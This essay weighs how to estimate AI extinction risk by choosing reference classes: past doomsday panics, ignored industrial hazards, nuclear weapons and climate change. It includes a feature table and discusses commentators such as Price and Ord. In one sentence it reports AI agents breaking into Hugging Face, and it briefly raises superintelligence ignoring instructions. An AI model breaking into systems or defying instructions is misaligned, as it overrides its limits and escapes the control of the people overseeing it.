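Anyone estimating the risk from AI by counting similar cases first has to decide which cases are similar. This is the reference-class problem, and for AI the choice of cases practically determines the estimate.

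Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică* relays a New York Times essay that treats AI as the latest in a series of panics, after climate change and Covid, with smaller ones about birth rates and smartphones. The essayist concedes that some of these fears will turn out to be more far-sighted than others. Covid and climate change were real dangers, so being on the list proves little. A record of predictions that the world would end can also contain only failures, because nobody would be around to record a success. If 100 such predictions had failed, a standard rule of thumb (add one to the successes and two to the total) would give the next one a 1 in 102 chance of coming true, but the rule doesn't account for this bias.

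Another choice is to treat AI as an ignored industrial hazard. Of Hansen and Tickner's 32 settled cases, 28 (88%) were real risks. This figure is much higher than 1 in 102 because it measures the chance of a different event. A "real risk" on their list means some harm to health or the environment, and none of the 28 caused human extinction. AI already meets that kind of standard, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The 88% is therefore a reason to take warnings about AI seriously in general, but it is almost no evidence about the chance of extinction.

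The remaining choice is to treat superintelligence as unprecedented, which leaves no past warnings to count. This seems closest to the truth, though there are partial precedents. *Existential Risks in an Age of Science* (Schliesser, 2026) points out that scientifically educated people have expected the end of the world before. The ancient Stoics believed that worlds repeatedly came to catastrophic ends, and astronomers after Newton worried about colliding planets. Nuclear weapons are the nearest precedent, because people who worked on them also feared catastrophe. There has been no full-scale nuclear war in eighty years, yet few people would call the fear of one a false alarm, because the bombs clearly exist and work, while people still disagree about both points for superintelligence.

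Each choice rests on an assumption about what kind of thing AI is, which is most of what people are arguing about. Comparing the cases feature by feature is probably more useful.

| | Is the mechanism understood? | Can people check the warning before the harm? | Is the harm reversible? | What does precaution cost? | Who gains if precaution is delayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Yes, though not the damage from extreme warming | Largely, against temperature records | Not for centuries | A new energy system | Fossil fuel producers and users |
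| Colliders | Only in speculative theories | Indirectly, from cosmic rays and old stars | No | Delayed research | Physicists and their laboratories |
| GM crops | For ordinary harms, but not for ruin | Largely, in food tests and field trials | Usually, but not if genes spread | Little in Europe, perhaps many lives in Asia | Seed companies, and people the crops would help |
| Year 2000 problem | Yes | Yes, by setting clocks forward | Mostly | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Organisations avoiding the repair bill |
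| Superintelligence | In outline, without a tested theory | Partly, from the behaviour of weaker systems | Not if it causes extinction | Unknown, possibly very large | AI companies and investors, and perhaps patients |

The worst outcome from superintelligence would be as irreversible as a collider disaster, but we have no evidence against it comparable to the survival of old stars, which reassured people about colliders. Precaution could be as expensive as it is for climate change, but without decades of measurements to justify the expense. Of the earlier cases, extreme warming and ruin from GM crops were the hardest to check, and experts still disagree most about how much precaution those two justify.

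### Is AI like climate change?

Some people dismiss warnings about both AI and climate change. Sinclair (2026) reports in *Good News! AI Dangers are a Hoax, Like Climate Change!* that President Trump compared AI warnings to the "Global Warming Scam". In *Why the AI Merchants of Doom are Dead Wrong*, published on the climate-sceptic site Watts Up With That, Worrall (2026) objected that hacking a weak computer system "does not equal global doomsday". He is right about that despite his site's record on climate, since people who reject every warning will be right about the false ones.

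Others accept one danger and reject the other. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) call claims of an imminent AI apocalypse spurious and consider the reckless growth of computing in the race for human-level AI a bigger threat. In an Arabic article in Asharq Al-Awsat, Chico Harlan quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks AI is a greater danger to humanity's survival than climate change. He also quotes Leah Stokes, a professor of environmental policy, who says climate change is already killing people while the threat from AI is hypothetical. Both could be right, since Ord is talking about extinction and Stokes about deaths that are already happening.

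In the AI debate, as in the climate debate, people use doubt as a reason to wait, and some have money at stake. Robinson Meyer of the news site Heatmap compared AI companies to Exxon, which campaigned to make climate science look unsettled after its own scientists had warned of "potentially catastrophic" warming. In *Artificial insinuations*, the climate sceptic Robson replies that everyone has talked about climate change for thirty years, so any plot to hide it failed. But a company can delay the response to a warning without silencing it. The comparison is weaker in another respect. Exxon's chief executive didn't publish essays about the dangers of oil, whereas Dario Amodei of Anthropic has publicly called for a slower pace in AI, even though his company keeps building it.

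Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, gives some rules for listening to warnings when money and pride are involved. Huw Price, a philosopher, helped run Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he has a stake in the subject. His main rule is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He also advises people to notice when they are attacking a messenger because they dislike the message. The night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded, engineers argued for hours that its rubber seals might fail in the cold. A NASA official said he was "appalled", and the engineers' own managers overruled them. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while NASA's own engineers thought the risk was about 1 in 100.

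Price accuses the journal *Nature* of a similar mistake in a 2023 editorial, which dismissed talk of extinction from AI as "fearmongering" and suggested that such talk helps technology firms. He argues that the editors couldn't have had the expertise to be so sure, and that anyone who wants to set the risk aside must show that it is extremely small. He suggests the rate of serious airline accidents, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. But Price doesn't say which precautions the risk would justify, and on Alan Randall's sliding scale a ban would need more evidence than an investigation would.

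In separate work on cold fusion, Price has argued that fear for their reputations can keep scientists away from unlikely but important possibilities. Scientists who take a disreputable subject seriously may lose their colleagues' respect, so few look into it and it stays disreputable. Someone who warns of a strange new danger can look gloomy and eccentric. Brysse and Oreskes suspected that a related fear makes climate scientists understate their results. Cold fusion is an odd example, because most physicists think the sceptics were right. The argument probably applied to AI for years, when talk of extinction sounded like science fiction. It applies less now that Nobel laureates and more than a thousand employees of AI companies have spoken up about the risk, and in some circles people may now be more embarrassed to give a low estimate than a high one.

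*Notes from the other existential risk*, by a climate campaigner, describes more mistakes that people worried about AI could repeat. The climate movement let many people believe that all would be lost if warming passed 1.5°C, and then had to explain that this was not so in 2024, the first full year above it. Arguing over the date when AI will match humans could create the same problem. Campaigners also treated adapting to a warmer world as surrender. In 1992 Al Gore called the belief that people could adapt to almost anything an "arrogant faith", though he had changed his mind by 2008. Campaigners also expected a big enough disaster to force governments to act, but floods and heatwaves have mostly failed to do so, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes a serious AI accident will lead to a ban.

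Warnings about climate change and AI differ most in their evidence. Climate projections have mostly matched decades of temperature records. Nobody has a model that calculates the probability of extinction from the amount of computing power or the number of safety researchers, so the accuracy of climate projections is not a reason to trust warnings about AI.

Climate change also has remedies that work, such as solar power and electric cars. Harlan reports that scientists once expected about 4°C of warming and now expect about 2.6°C under current policies and trends. Researchers don't yet have a comparable remedy for a superintelligence that ignores instructions.

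In one respect, AI should be easier to deal with than climate change. Billions of people cause climate change, while only a handful of companies and perhaps one or two dozen governments matter for the most advanced AI. An agreement among them would be far simpler than a climate treaty, but this advantage may not last. The campaigner cites researchers at GovAI, an institute that studies AI policy, who say that controlling which systems get built becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. China's role is also hard to predict. Many climate campaigners used to see it as an obstacle, but it now makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels.

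The promised benefits of AI make restraint harder. As the campaigner observes, nobody claimed that fossil fuels would cure cancer. But fossil fuels already heated people's homes and helped grow much of their food when the warnings began, so giving them up meant losing something people had. Most of the benefits people would give up by banning superintelligence are still forecasts, often from the same companies whose forecasts of extinction the sceptics reject.
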